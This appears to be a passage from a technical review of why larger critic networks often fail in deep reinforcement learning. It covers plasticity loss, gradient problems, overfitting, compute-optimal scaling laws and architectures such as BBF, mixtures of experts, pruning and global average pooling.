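Large targets can make a network worse at learning new ones, even when the large targets never change. If an agent can earn a reward at every step, its values can become large in every state. The critic then has to represent a large constant plus the small differences that decide which action is best. Lyle and colleagues imitated this by training networks on fixed random targets with a constant added. The larger the constant, the worse the networks were at learning new targets afterwards. Two-hot classification removed the problem in a simple DQN task with a discount factor of 0.99. This may be another reason critics trained as classifiers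 do better.

Layer normalization combined with a penalty on large weights largely prevented plasticity loss in the classification tests. In reinforcement learning, the penalty interfered with training on Atari. Layer normalization alone improved results modestly on Atari and more for SAC on humanoid tasks. The study separates the causes of plasticity loss but doesn't establish how any of them depends on network size.

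Shuffling labels may be a poor way to imitate reinforcement learning, because an agent's targets usually drift, although they can jump when it discovers a new reward. Lyle and colleagues changed between 1% and 100% of CIFAR-10's labels at a time, keeping the total number of changes the same. Changing 1% at a time did little harm, while larger, sudden changes did much more. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) also finds that gradual change causes less plasticity loss.

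### Vanishing gradients in deep networks

Creus Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of network size directly in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with six convolutional layers and varied the number and width of the fully connected layers that followed, which gave networks of 2.4 million to 80 million parameters.

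With fixed labels, deep and shallow networks both fitted the data well. When the labels were reshuffled during training, shallow networks partly recovered but deep ones collapsed. Gradients also became smaller in deeper and wider networks, which did not happen with fixed labels.

Depth can shrink gradients as well as make them explode, because each layer rescales them. If every layer halves the gradient, only 0.4% of it is left after eight layers. Dead units make the shrinkage worse because they block the gradient completely.

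The researchers found the same pattern in PQN, a relative of DQN that learns from many games in parallel and relies on layer normalization for stability, without a target network or replay buffer. On Atari, only its shallow networks scored well. In deeper ones, the gradients almost vanished, more units became dormant and the effective rank fell. The loss also became almost flat around the current weights, so small changes to them made little difference. DQN and Rainbow had shrinking gradients and falling scores too. The deepest of the narrow networks had only 4.5 million parameters, so a network did not have to be very large to fail.

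Creus Castanyer and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first was to send the output of the encoder, the network's convolutional layers, directly to every later layer. A gradient from any later layer can then reach the encoder without passing through all the layers between. Sinha and colleagues had used similar connections in 2020, feeding SAC's input into every hidden layer, but their aim was to preserve information on its way forward.

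The other remedy was a different optimizer. Basic gradient descent takes a step in proportion to the gradient $g$. A second-order method also takes account of the loss's curvature, which a matrix $H$ describes:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, H^{-1} g.$$

This lengthens the step in directions where the loss is nearly flat. But for a layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, $H$ would have about a trillion entries. A Kronecker-factored optimizer approximates $H$ as $A \otimes B$, the Kronecker product of two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices with about 2 million entries in total. Adam instead adjusts the step for each weight separately.

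On ten representative Atari games, either remedy alone kept PQN's deep networks trainable, and combining them worked even better. On all 57 games, with three runs per game, PQN with both remedies beat ordinary PQN in 90% of games, with a median improvement of 83%. These results show that the remedies help, but they don't show that larger networks do, because each remedy also improved shallow networks.

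Each extra direct connection from the encoder raised the average score on the ten games, from 0.25 when only the first of five blocks received the encoder's output to 0.58 when all five did. On this scale, random play scores 0 and a human scores 1.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues tried nine alternatives to their remedies, one at a time. Eight, including weight decay and other activation functions, averaged no better than random play. The ninth, a learning rate twelve times higher, averaged 0.16 and did better than the combined remedies on *Kung-Fu Master*. A rate twelve times lower did not help. These results suggest the steps were too small, whereas the large networks of the 2021 study may have needed smaller ones.

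The new optimizer also helped agents with an actor. SimBa, a network design from 2024, combines residual connections with layer normalization. As their SimBa networks grew, SAC and DDPG did worse with SimBa's usual optimizer, a version of Adam, but better with the Kronecker-factored one. Such an optimizer isn't always enough, though. ACKTR uses one, and its score on HalfCheetah still collapsed when Henderson and colleagues gave it a larger critic.

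The remedies also improved most of the offline methods that Park and colleagues had compared. On the largest humanoid maze, several methods went from mostly failing to scoring nearly perfectly. Poor optimization may therefore explain part of the failure that Park and colleagues attributed to long chains of predictions.

The optimizer raised PQN's training time from 51 minutes to about two hours for the smallest network, and from 87 minutes to almost eight hours for the largest.

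### Exploding gradients in 2021, vanishing gradients in 2025

Bjorck and colleagues saw gradients grow and spike in a large network that was failing, while Creus Castanyer and colleagues saw them shrink. The most obvious difference is in architecture, since the large networks of 2021 already had residual connections and PQN's fully connected layers had none.

But residual connections don't rule out vanishing gradients. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports on enlarging SimBa from 4.5 million to 109 million parameters on humanoid and dog tasks. In the large critics, more units became dormant and the gradients collapsed late in training. The small critics had neither problem, and the actors were largely unaffected.

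| | Bjorck and colleagues | Creus Castanyer and colleagues | *Network Sparsity* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | SAC and DDPG | PQN, DQN and Rainbow | SAC and DDPG |
| Large networks | Residual connections and layer normalization | Plain fully connected layers, normalized in PQN | Residual connections and layer normalization |
| Gradients in failing networks | Grew, with sharp spikes | Shrank almost to zero | Shrank late in training, in the critic |
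| What helped | Spectral normalization | Direct connections from the encoder and a new optimizer | Removing most weights at random before training |

These failures may have different causes. Spectral normalization limits how much a layer can amplify a signal, so there is little reason to expect it to help when the signal is already too weak.

Exploding gradients and gradients that are too small could also be stages of one failure. Lyle and colleagues' label-switching test showed that large updates can kill units, and dead units block gradients. Gradients that explode early in training could therefore become too small later. None of these studies followed a network from one state to the other.

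Small gradients can also result from failure. The gradient of a squared TD error is proportional to the error itself, so an agent that never finds a reward and predicts zero everywhere has zero gradient, even if its network is still able to learn. The CIFAR-10 test largely avoids this problem, because the deep classifiers still had many wrong answers to correct when their gradients were small.

Small gradients don't necessarily slow learning, because Adam largely cancels a uniform change in their size. The problem is more serious when units receive no gradient, or when useful gradients are too weak to distinguish from noise.

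### Whether plasticity loss causes poor scaling

The CIFAR-10 experiment is the best evidence that changing targets can make depth harmful. The same networks trained well on fixed labels, and the experiment had no critic, exploration or bootstrapping that could explain the result. But completely reshuffling the labels is a harsher change than most in reinforcement learning, and shuffled labels may be harder to fit than real ones even for a new network. Training a newly initialized deep network on one shuffled set would show how much of the collapse was due to earlier training.

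Large networks do not always lose plasticity sooner. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting word embeddings) on eight languages in turn. Each turn used 5 billion tokens, or pieces of text. From time to time, they tested how efficiently a copy of each model learned Vietnamese. Every model eventually got worse at this, but larger ones held out longer. The number of turns before the decline began was roughly

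$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.83},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters. Doubling a model's size therefore delayed the decline by about 77%. These models have residual connections and layer normalization, and they predict the next token instead of bootstrapped values, so they are only indirect evidence about critics. Still, they agree with the 2022 digit experiment that size can protect plasticity.

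The usual warning signs are unreliable as well. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that neither dormant units nor weight size consistently tracked the decline. Their 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse at learning Vietnamese after its share of dormant units had stopped rising. *AltNet* (2025), which proposes a new way to reset agents, concludes that loss of plasticity is hard to detect directly because its underlying cause is unknown. Finding more dormant units in a large critic therefore doesn't prove that they caused its low score.

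Interventions provide better evidence, but they rarely change only one thing. In the SimBa experiments, resets greatly improved the large networks but did not improve equally large ones with most of their weights removed. This suggests that the full networks had a fault that resets could repair. It does not show whether the fault was lost plasticity or bad value estimates, or whether resets would have helped small networks as much.

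A more direct test would stop agents of several sizes partway through training, fix their data and targets, and compare how well each network learns from them with how well a newly initialized network of the same size does. If the old network's disadvantage grew with size, and removing that disadvantage restored the benefit of a larger network, the results would be convincing evidence that plasticity loss causes poor scaling. Sokar and colleagues made a similar comparison between old and new networks, but only at DQN's standard size.

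Plasticity loss is not always the main problem, even in agents of ordinary size. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC on three control tasks with varying amounts of noise in the observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the observations became noisier. But in the most difficult noisy settings, unstable TD learning did more damage than gradual plasticity loss.

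## Too little data, and how large a network a budget warrants

A network that has kept its ability to learn may still have too little data to learn from. Scarce data could favour small networks in three ways. First, a large network might overfit by memorizing the few samples it has. Second, rewards might carry too little information to set millions of weights. Either problem would make a large network perform badly. Third, a large network might learn well but use so much computation per sample that a smaller one, trained on more samples, does better on the same compute budget.

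### Whether large critics overfit

Bjorck and colleagues rejected overfitting as the cause of failure in 2021 because a failing critic's loss rose on its own training data, but they checked this on only one task. A more direct test is to measure the critic's TD error on transitions held out of training. A critic that has memorized its replay buffer should have a low error on the buffer and a high one on the held-out transitions.

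*Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used held-out transitions to find out why SAC gets worse when it makes more updates per environment step. Its main example was a simulated fish that has to swim to a target, trained with 1, 3, 9 or 20 updates per step. The researchers recorded one successful agent's data and replayed it to all the others, so that no agent could suffer from its own poor exploration. More updates still hurt performance, even when the researchers shuffled the recording to mix early and late data, so changes in the data can't be the whole cause. The bootstrapped targets still changed, though, and Sokar and colleagues traced most dormant units to changing targets.

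Next, the researchers tried to pick the best of the four update ratios from a single measurement, without looking at the scores. With the ratios ranked from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), a random choice would average 2.5. On the fish task, picking the agent with the lowest held-out TD error gave an average rank of 1.36, while picking by TD error on the training data gave 2.44, hardly better than random. Across seven tasks, the gap was much smaller, with an average rank of 1.61 for held-out error and 1.70 for training error.

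Held-out error also helped choose between regularizers, methods that discourage a network from fitting its data too closely. No single regularizer worked on every task. Resets did well on the MuJoCo tasks but poorly on some Control Suite tasks, and a penalty on large weights did the reverse. Li and colleagues trained several agents with different regularizers on a shared buffer and usually let the agent with the lowest held-out error choose the actions. Over 13 tasks, this combination had an average rank of 3.15 among seven methods, compared with 3.60 for the best single regularizer.

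These results are consistent with overfitting but don't prove it. The researchers pointed out that a high held-out TD error can have other causes, such as the critic overrating actions that are missing from the data. The experiment was also about too many updates, and all its networks had two layers of 256 units, so it doesn't show whether a larger critic would have overfitted more.

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, varied critic size in BRO and SimbaV2, two agents based on SAC whose residual, normalized critics were already known to work when large. The critics were 256 to 4,096 units wide, the batches held 4 to 4,096 transitions, and the agents made one to eight updates per step. The researchers ran a full grid of settings on four humanoid tasks, using the widest critics only to check predictions. They collected held-out data by running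 the same policy in a second copy of the simulator with a different random seed.

Larger critics had lower TD errors on both the training data and held-out data. This is the opposite of ordinary overfitting, in which a larger network improves on its training data but gets worse on new data. The published curves come from one task, in which a humanoid has to crawl.

Large batches caused a kind of overfitting in small critics. A larger batch reduced the training error at every width, but for critics 256 or 512 units wide, the held-out error stopped falling or began to rise beyond a certain batch size. Wider critics could use much larger batches before this happened.

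Fu and colleagues attributed this to shared weights, which also cause the trouble in the two-state example of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. A small critic can't adjust its predictions for different states independently, so fitting the targets in one batch also changes its predictions for other states. The target network then turns those accidental changes into new targets. A large batch makes each update more precise, which makes the problem worse if the targets are bad.

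Their formula for the best batch size on the crawling task shows how strong the effect is. For a critic with $N$ parameters and $\sigma$ updates per step, it is

$$B(\sigma, N) = \frac{1681}{\sigma^{0.30}\left(1 + 6.01\times 10^{7}\, N^{-1.12}\right)}.$$

With one update per step, this gives a batch size of about 135 for a critic with one million parameters and about 900 for one with ten million. With eight updates per step, the batch sizes fall to about 72 and 480. The formula is rough, but the exact batch size matters little, because across the grid, training with batches two to four times too large took only about 18% more data.

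### The critic that only copied targets

To find out whether the targets were the cause, Fu and colleagues trained a second, "passive" critic alongside the main one. It learned to match the main critic's targets but did not affect them or the actor. Its training was therefore ordinary supervised learning, except that the targets kept changing.

When a main critic 512 units wide produced the targets, even a passive critic 2,048 units wide had a high held-out error, and on the crawling task this error could rise during training. When the main critic was 2,048 units wide, passive critics of 512 or 1,024 units matched its targets quite well, and their held-out error fell. Small passive critics underfit somewhat, but this mattered much less than which main critic produced the targets.

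This is good evidence that a small critic can produce targets that are hard to learn from, whereas the usual worry is that networks are too large. But the held-out error measures agreement with the main critic's targets, which may be wrong. The main critic also trained the actor, so agents with different main critics collected different data. Replaying one recording to all of them, as Li and colleagues did, would remove that difference.

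The results also apply only to architectures that other researchers had already stabilized. A plain critic of the same width might diverge long before it overfit, as the 2,048-unit critics of Bu and colleagues did on Walker2d. The experiment does show that critics don't have to be small when data is scarce, provided training is stable.

Even with these architectures, larger networks did not always do better. On a task where a humanoid has to stand up, critics of 2,048 units did worse than critics of 1,024 when there were few updates per step. For 13 other tasks, the researchers reused older results, all with a batch size of 128, and on some of these tasks a larger critic or more updates lowered performance. They blamed the fixed batch size, which is plausible given their formula. The learning rate seems to have mattered less. The best rate fell somewhat as critics grew, but at the recommended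 sizes the usual rate of 0.0003 did about as well.

### How much information a reward carries

In a 2016 talk, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun made the best-known argument about how little information reinforcement learning provides. He compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. He based the comparison on how much feedback each sample provides. A system that predicts the missing parts of a video gets millions of bits per sample, and one that learns from human labels gets perhaps ten to ten thousand. A reinforcement learning agent only occasionally gets a reward, a number that carries a few bits.

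Information theory makes the argument precise for a task that the agent either passes or fails. If it passes with probability $p$, the result of one episode carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when $p$ is one half, the most it can ever be. At a success rate of 1% it is 0.08 bits, because the agent nearly always fails and learns almost nothing from another failure. A hundred such episodes provide about 8 bits. By comparison, a single word piece from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to 15.6 bits.

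An agent with a few thousand bits of reward may still be able to train a network with a million weights, because training doesn't have to set every weight independently. It starts from random weights and moves toward functions that gradient descent finds easily, so most weights never need a precise value. Image classifiers often have more weights than training pictures and still generalize well.

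If an agent has had only 8 bits of feedback, even a network with a thousand weights has to be trained on those 8 bits. The small network would have an advantage if its limited range of functions happened to exclude bad policies while keeping good ones, but nothing guarantees this. Scarce feedback is therefore a better reason to gather more data than to shrink the network.

Agents also learn from information other than rewards. Each transition shows what an action led to, and a critic uses this to spread the value of a rare reward back to earlier states. OFENet and DreamerV3 also train on the observations themselves. AlphaGo Zero's smaller network had about 24 million parameters and trained on 4.9 million games, whose results carried at most 4.9 million bits, or about 0.2 bits per parameter, but its tree search also provided a much more detailed target for every move.

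Many of the tasks on which small networks became standard give frequent rewards. A MuJoCo robot gets a reward at every step, based on its speed and energy use. The pass-or-fail calculation fits a game like *Montezuma's Revenge*, or a language model that gets one mark for a long answer, far better than the walking tasks for which researchers settled on 256 units.

### The best size for a fixed amount of computation

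Training a network of $N$ parameters on $E$ environment steps takes computation roughly proportional to $N \times E$, so doubling the network's size on a fixed compute budget halves the data. The compute-optimal size lies somewhere between a tiny network trained on a lot of data and a huge one trained on very little.

For language models, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) found that parameters and training text should grow in about equal proportion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter.

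The same measurement is harder in reinforcement learning because game scores don't rise smoothly. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooting game, raising the score from 0 to 10 takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going from 10 to 20 takes little more skill. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) replaces an agent's score with its "intrinsic performance", which is the least computation with which a network of any size in the same family could reach that score. If reaching a score of 15 takes at least $10^{16}$ operations, then every agent that scores 15 has an intrinsic performance of $10^{16}$, even if it took ten times as much computation to train.

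They trained agents with PPO and a close relative of it on three games with randomly generated levels, a one-against-one version of Dota 2, and a toy task based on handwritten digits. Intrinsic performance $I$ followed the formula

$$\frac{1}{I^{\beta}} = (N_c/N)^{\alpha_N} + (E_c/E)^{\alpha_E}.$$

Here $N_c$, $E_c$ and the exponents are constants fitted to each task. The first term is the shortfall from having too small a network, and the second is the shortfall from having too little data. Minimizing their sum while $N \times E = C$ stays fixed gives the optimal size:

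$$N \propto C^{\,\alpha_E/(\alpha_N + \alpha_E)}.$$

For the hard version of StarPilot, $\alpha_N$ was 0.453 and $\alpha_E$ was 0.533, so the optimal network size grows as computation to the power 0.54. In the experiments that varied width, this exponent was between 0.40 and 0.65 for the three games with generated levels. For Dota 2 it was about 0.76. Hilton and colleagues warned against taking these values literally, partly because they compared budgets using snapshots of one long run instead of tuning a separate run for each budget.

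On every task except the digit task, the best network for a given compute budget was smaller than in language or image modelling, sometimes by a factor of about a hundred. For $10^{18}$ operations, the formulas for optimal size give about 91 million parameters for a language model and 0.9 million for Dota 2.

In the formula, a larger $N$ still always improves performance if the amount of data stays the same. By extrapolation, an infinitely wide network would need only about half as many steps on StarPilot as the largest one in the experiments. The small networks did better because they could train on far more experience with the same computation.

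### Why delayed rewards favour small networks

Hilton and colleagues suspected that the optimal networks were small because an agent has to work out which of its many actions earned a reward. They tested this with the digit task, where the agent labels one image per step and immediately gets a reward of 1 or 0. Each answer affects only its own reward. But the researchers could make the algorithm give an action credit for later rewards as well, by raising the discount factor:

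$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{2}{h+1}.$$

With a horizon of $h = 1$, the discount factor is 0 and each action gets credit only for its own reward. The usual discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to a horizon of 199. Since the later rewards have nothing to do with the action, they only add noise. The researchers showed that the variance of the policy gradient should then be approximately

$$\Sigma + \Pi\left(h + \frac{1}{h} - 2\right),$$

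where $\Sigma$ comes from the task itself and $\Pi$ from the misplaced credit. For long horizons, this grows in proportion to $h$. A batch twice as large halves the variance, so the data needed should also grow in proportion to $h$ once the misplaced credit dominates.

The experimental results were largely consistent with this. The number of steps needed to label 99% of digits correctly rose almost linearly with the horizon, except at very short horizons. With longer horizons, each network size also needed a larger budget before it became the best choice, so the best network for any fixed budget was smaller.

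The theory leaves out exploration and assumes that each step is independent of the last, which is false in almost every real task. Still, it gives a reason to use small networks even when large ones train well. If rewards are a noisy measure of how good individual actions are, an agent needs a lot of experience to average out the noise, and a small network needs less compute for each step of experience.

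Another possible reason is that the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much computation a network needs. A convolutional layer uses each weight at many positions in the image, so a convolutional network with a million weights can need far more computation than a language model of the same size. Hilton and colleagues thought this might explain some of the differences between tasks, but not the largest ones.

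### StarPilot and Craftax in 2026

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with more careful tuning. They trained A2C agents on StarPilot and on Craftax, a game in which the agent fights enemies and descends through a series of levels. To find the best batch size and learning rate, they first tried 49 combinations with four network sizes at each of seven budgets. The best batch size rose with the budget, while the best learning rate hardly changed.

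They then trained networks of several widths at each of six budgets, with ten runs per width, and plotted performance against size. The plot for each budget was roughly an arch, and its peak gave the best size. To measure performance smoothly, they had every agent play the same 1,024 reserved levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated Elo ratings from the wins, as in chess.

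Because Craftax and StarPilot agents use convolutional layers, Zheng and colleagues measured size by the training computation spent on each frame, $M$. With $D$ frames, the total is $C = M \times D$. They found

$$M \propto C^{0.44} \ \text{(StarPilot)}, \qquad M \propto C^{0.43} \ \text{(Craftax)}.$$

For Craftax, 100 times the budget therefore warrants a network that uses $100^{0.43} \approx 7$ times the computation per frame, trained on $100^{0.57} \approx 14$ times as many frames.

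The researchers fitted these laws on budgets of up to $10^{17}$ operations and tested them at $10^{18}$. For Craftax, the predicted optimum was within 3% of the measured optimum of $2.65 \times 10^7$ operations per frame. For StarPilot, the prediction was 31% too high, but a network of the predicted size performed almost as well as the best one.

The Craftax optimum implies a limit on the number of parameters. Training takes about six operations for each use of a weight, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. If the network uses every weight at least once per frame, it can have at most $2.65 \times 10^7 / 6$, or about 4.4 million, parameters. It would train on about 38 billion frames.

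A language model also needs about six operations per parameter for each training token. Training a model with $N$ parameters on 20 tokens per parameter therefore takes $C = 6N \times 20N = 120N^2$ operations. A budget of $10^{18}$ operations is enough for 91 million parameters and 1.8 billion tokens. The Craftax network is at most a twentieth of that size and has at least 8,500 frames per parameter, compared with the language model's 20 tokens.

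| Task | Best size for $10^{18}$ operations | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 91 million parameters | 20 tokens per parameter |
| StarPilot, easy version | 3.4 million | Formula of Hilton and colleagues |
| Dota 2, one against one | 0.9 million | Formula of Hilton and colleagues |
| Craftax | At most 4.4 million | Measured by Zheng and colleagues |

The Craftax agent scored 54.0% with ten times the budget, compared with a previous best of 20.6%. It trained on 135 billion frames and, by the same calculation, had at most about 12 million parameters. The earlier agent had used 4 billion frames, so much of the improvement came from the extra data. The result is still striking for a simple algorithm from 2016 and a network that would be tiny in language modelling.

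The study covered only one algorithm, which trains its policy with a score-function gradient, and varied only the width of the networks. Its laws therefore can't predict the best network size for SAC or the effect of adding layers.

### A stretch where the smaller network won

On Craftax, the best network size did not always grow with the budget. Zheng and colleagues compared two networks over a range of small budgets. The larger one did better at $10^{14}$ operations, fell behind at $3 \times 10^{14}$, and was ahead again at $10^{15}$.

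They suggested that the agent was replacing one skill with another. On most levels of Craftax, the agent must defeat eight enemies before it can go down to the next. On the first level the way down is already open, but stone surrounds it, so reaching it is harder than fighting. The agents first learned to fight. At around $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations, they learned to reach the dungeon below and began to fight less, although fighting still earned rewards.

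An agent that keeps its old skills while learning new ones needs enough capacity for all of them, which favours a larger network. If the agent instead loses one skill as it learns another, it can reuse the same weights, and a smaller network has the advantage because it trains on more frames for the same computation.

The researchers linked this to ray interference, which Schaul, Borsa and colleagues at DeepMind had described in *Ray Interference* (2019). Once an agent gets better at one skill, it uses that skill more often and collects more data about it, while its other skills get less practice. Learning can then go through a series of plateaus, with the agent improving at one skill at a time even when learning several together would be better.

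The success rates for fighting and for entering the dungeon fit this account, but it remains a conjecture. It could be tested by changing the game so that the agent also had to defeat enemies to leave the first level. The agent could then no longer drop that skill, and if the account is right, the smaller network should lose its temporary lead.

### When samples cost more than computation

The scaling laws above count only the computation in the network. Simulators also take resources to run, and real robots take far more. Hilton and colleagues included the environment by treating it as if it were another network, with $N_e$ parameters, so that total computation is proportional to $(N + N_e)E$. Suppose one step of the simulator takes as much computation as running a network of a million parameters. Cutting the agent from 100,000 parameters to 10,000 reduces the computation per step by only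 8%, and the smaller agent will probably need more steps. It is usually wasteful to train a network that takes far fewer resources to run than its environment.

An off-policy agent has another option, which is to make more updates on the data it already has. Fu and colleagues modelled the number of samples needed to reach a given score as

$$D(\sigma, N) = D_{\min} + \left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha} + \left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta},$$

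where $a$, $b$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants that depend on the score. More updates and larger critics both reduce the data needed, but neither can push it below $D_{\min}$. They compared three ways to spend a larger budget. Increasing both updates and critic size in the best proportion needed the least data. Increasing only the size needed 11% more on average, and increasing only the number of updates needed 26% more. Larger critics were therefore the better single investment.

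Budget is a weaker explanation for small networks on robot tasks with slow simulators, because most papers on those tasks compared agents by how much they learned from a fixed number of samples and ignored how much computation they used. A larger network that trained reliably would have done better on such a test. Few people used one, which suggests that larger networks failed or that nobody tried hard enough to make them work.

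Tests with few samples may also have made large networks look worse than they were. Researchers raised the number of updates per step to get the most from little data, but SAC is least stable when that number is high. Rankings from a short test also may not hold in a long one. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, compared older Atari algorithms on two standard tests, one with 100,000 interactions and one with 200 million frames.

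Algorithms such as C51, which predict a whole distribution of returns, were among the strongest in the long test. In the short test, the dueling network, a simpler 2016 variant of DQN, had a median score of 23% of human performance, against 9% for C51. But the ranking depends on the choice of average, since C51 had a slightly higher mean score, 31% against 29%.

The choice of comparison mattered. The Atari version of DrQ, which trains on randomly shifted images, had appeared to beat a version of Rainbow by 82%. The DrQ paper hadn't compared it with the dueling network it was built on. When Korkmaz did, DrQ's advantage over that network was 11%.

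Korkmaz also gave a theoretical reason why rankings can reverse. It concerns critics that are linear in $d$ fixed features. Leaving out constants and the length of each episode, the total reward such an agent loses over $K$ episodes, compared with a perfect one, grows like

$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon K,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error that remains because the features can't represent the values exactly. Take a small critic with $d = 25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, and a large one with $d = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$. After 10,000 episodes the small critic has lost 3,500 and the large one 10,100. After a million episodes the losses are 125,000 and 110,000, so the large critic is ahead.

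In this theory, a larger critic needs more data before its size helps. But neither the theory nor the Atari comparison shows that a deep network should be small when data are scarce, because the theory describes linear critics and the comparison varied the type of prediction, not the width or depth of the hidden layers. Fu and colleagues' deep, stabilized critics generally needed fewer samples as they grew.

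## Architectures that let critics grow, 2022 to 2026

Fu and colleagues enlarged critics from BRO and SimbaV2, two of several recent designs whose performance improves with size. These designs offer evidence about why earlier critics failed to improve with size, because the changes that let the new ones grow may correct the original fault. But most of the designs change several things at once, so experiments that remove one part at a time are more informative about the cause than the final scores.

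### BBF: a large network with two hours of data

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) studies how to enlarge a network when the agent may play each Atari game for only 100,000 steps, about two hours. Its agent, BBF, has no actor. BBF uses IMPALA's 15-layer residual network with every layer four times as wide, which gives most of the convolutional layers 16 times as many weights. It makes eight updates per step, whereas DQN makes one every four steps.

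BBF's average score over the middle half of its runs on 26 games was above human level and about twice that of its predecessor, SR-SPR. Across all 55 games, with some randomness added to the controls, it roughly matched a 2015 DQN trained on 500 times as much data.

A larger network was not enough by itself to improve performance. SR-SPR scored best at one or two times the standard width, and its score collapsed at greater widths. BBF kept improving up to four times the standard width and did about as well at eight times.

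SR-SPR already had periodic resets and a self-supervised task, in which the network predicts its own features for future frames. In the form SR-SPR used them, these two parts can't be what lets BBF grow. BBF's resets are harsher. Every 40,000 updates, it moves the convolutional weights halfway toward new random values, compared with a fifth of the way in SR-SPR, and completely reinitializes the later layers. BBF also adds weight decay, which steadily pulls weights toward zero. After each reset, its targets use ten real rewards before the critic's prediction, falling to three over the next 10,000 updates.

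Removing any of these parts lowered BBF's score. *Reinforcement Learning* ranks the larger network as the most important part, followed by the number of updates and the resets. But the ablations started from the full-size agent, so they show which parts a large network needs in order to perform well, but not which change first made larger networks better than smaller ones.

The target network provides better evidence about the cause. Several earlier agents did without one on this test, and adding one to SR-SPR helped only somewhat, but BBF depended on it at both update ratios that Schwarzer and colleagues tested. Target networks mainly steady bootstrapped targets, so this suggests that unsteady targets harm larger critics more. Averaging several critics might also steady the targets, but *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) describes combining ensembles with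 networks like BBF's as largely unexplored.

### Experts, pruning and pooling

Researchers found three different ways to make large networks work with longer training on Atari. Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL*, enlarged only the dense layer that follows the convolutional encoder. Making this layer eight times as wide lowered Rainbow's score over 20 games by about 40%. They then replaced the layer with a soft mixture of experts, in which several copies of the layer each receive a different blend of the encoder's output. Going from one expert to eight raised the score by 20%.

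The encoder's output is a grid, and each position $i$ in the grid has a vector of features $x_i$. An expert's input is a weighted average of these vectors:

$$\tilde{x}_j = \sum_i D_{ij}\,x_i, \qquad D_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i^{\top}\phi_j)}{\sum_{k}\exp(x_k^{\top}\phi_j)}.$$

The network learns the vector $\phi_j$, which determines the positions that input $j$ draws on. An ordinary dense layer instead has a separate weight for every feature at every position.

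When Obando-Ceron and colleagues shrank the experts so that all eight together were about as large as the original layer, performance stayed the same, so the benefit did not come from the extra weights. In Rainbow, even a single expert did better than the ordinary layer. The agents with experts had very few dormant units, but the researchers declined to name a cause.

*In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network* (Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro, 2024) describes the second method, which gradually removes the weights closest to zero. If pruning starts at time $t_0$ and ends at $t_1$, the share removed by time $t$ is

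$$s_t = 0.95\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{t - t_0}{t_1 - t_0}\right)^3\right].$$

Pruning runs from 20% to 80% of the way through training, and halfway through training the network has lost 83% of its weights. In tests on 15 games, unpruned DQN and Rainbow agents got worse as their residual networks grew wider, while the pruned ones improved. The best pruned networks beat the standard unpruned ones by about 60% with DQN and 50% with Rainbow.

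A network three times as wide has at most about nine times as many weights, so after losing 95% of them it is less than half the size of the standard network. The large network was therefore useful during training, even though the agent did not need most of its weights at the end. A new network that had only the remaining connections from the start, with the same initial weights, did worse than both the pruned and the unpruned network.

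Obando-Ceron and colleagues also tested whether the wide networks did badly only because of their settings. Dividing the learning rate by the width multiplier improved the unpruned agents, so comparisons that keep the learning rate fixed exaggerate the harm from size, but the pruned agents still performed better. Pruning beat resets, weight decay and ReDo at every width. The effect of width depended on the architecture too, since DQN with its original three convolutional layers improved with width even without pruning.

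*Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar and Castro, 2025) offered one explanation for both results. The usual network flattens the encoder's output into a single list before the first dense layer. With 32 feature maps of 11 by 11 values and a dense layer of 512 units, this connection has nearly 2 million weights. Mixture-of-experts layers reduce the number of weights per input by sharing them across positions, and pruning removes most of the weights.

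Researchers compared a Rainbow network made four times as wide throughout with one in which they widened only the first dense layer, to reach the same parameter count. The two performed equally badly. Most of the dormant units were in the dense layer, and few were in the encoder. Pruning only the connection between the encoder and the dense layer worked better than pruning the whole network.

Their own remedy is to replace each feature map $F^c$, of height $H$ and width $W$, with its average:

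$$g^c = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} F^c_{ij}.$$

In the example above, pooling leaves 32 inputs and 16,384 weights. With pooling, Rainbow improved as its dense layer grew to eight times the standard width. It also benefited from a deeper network, which had hurt the ordinary agent. Pooling also reduces computation.

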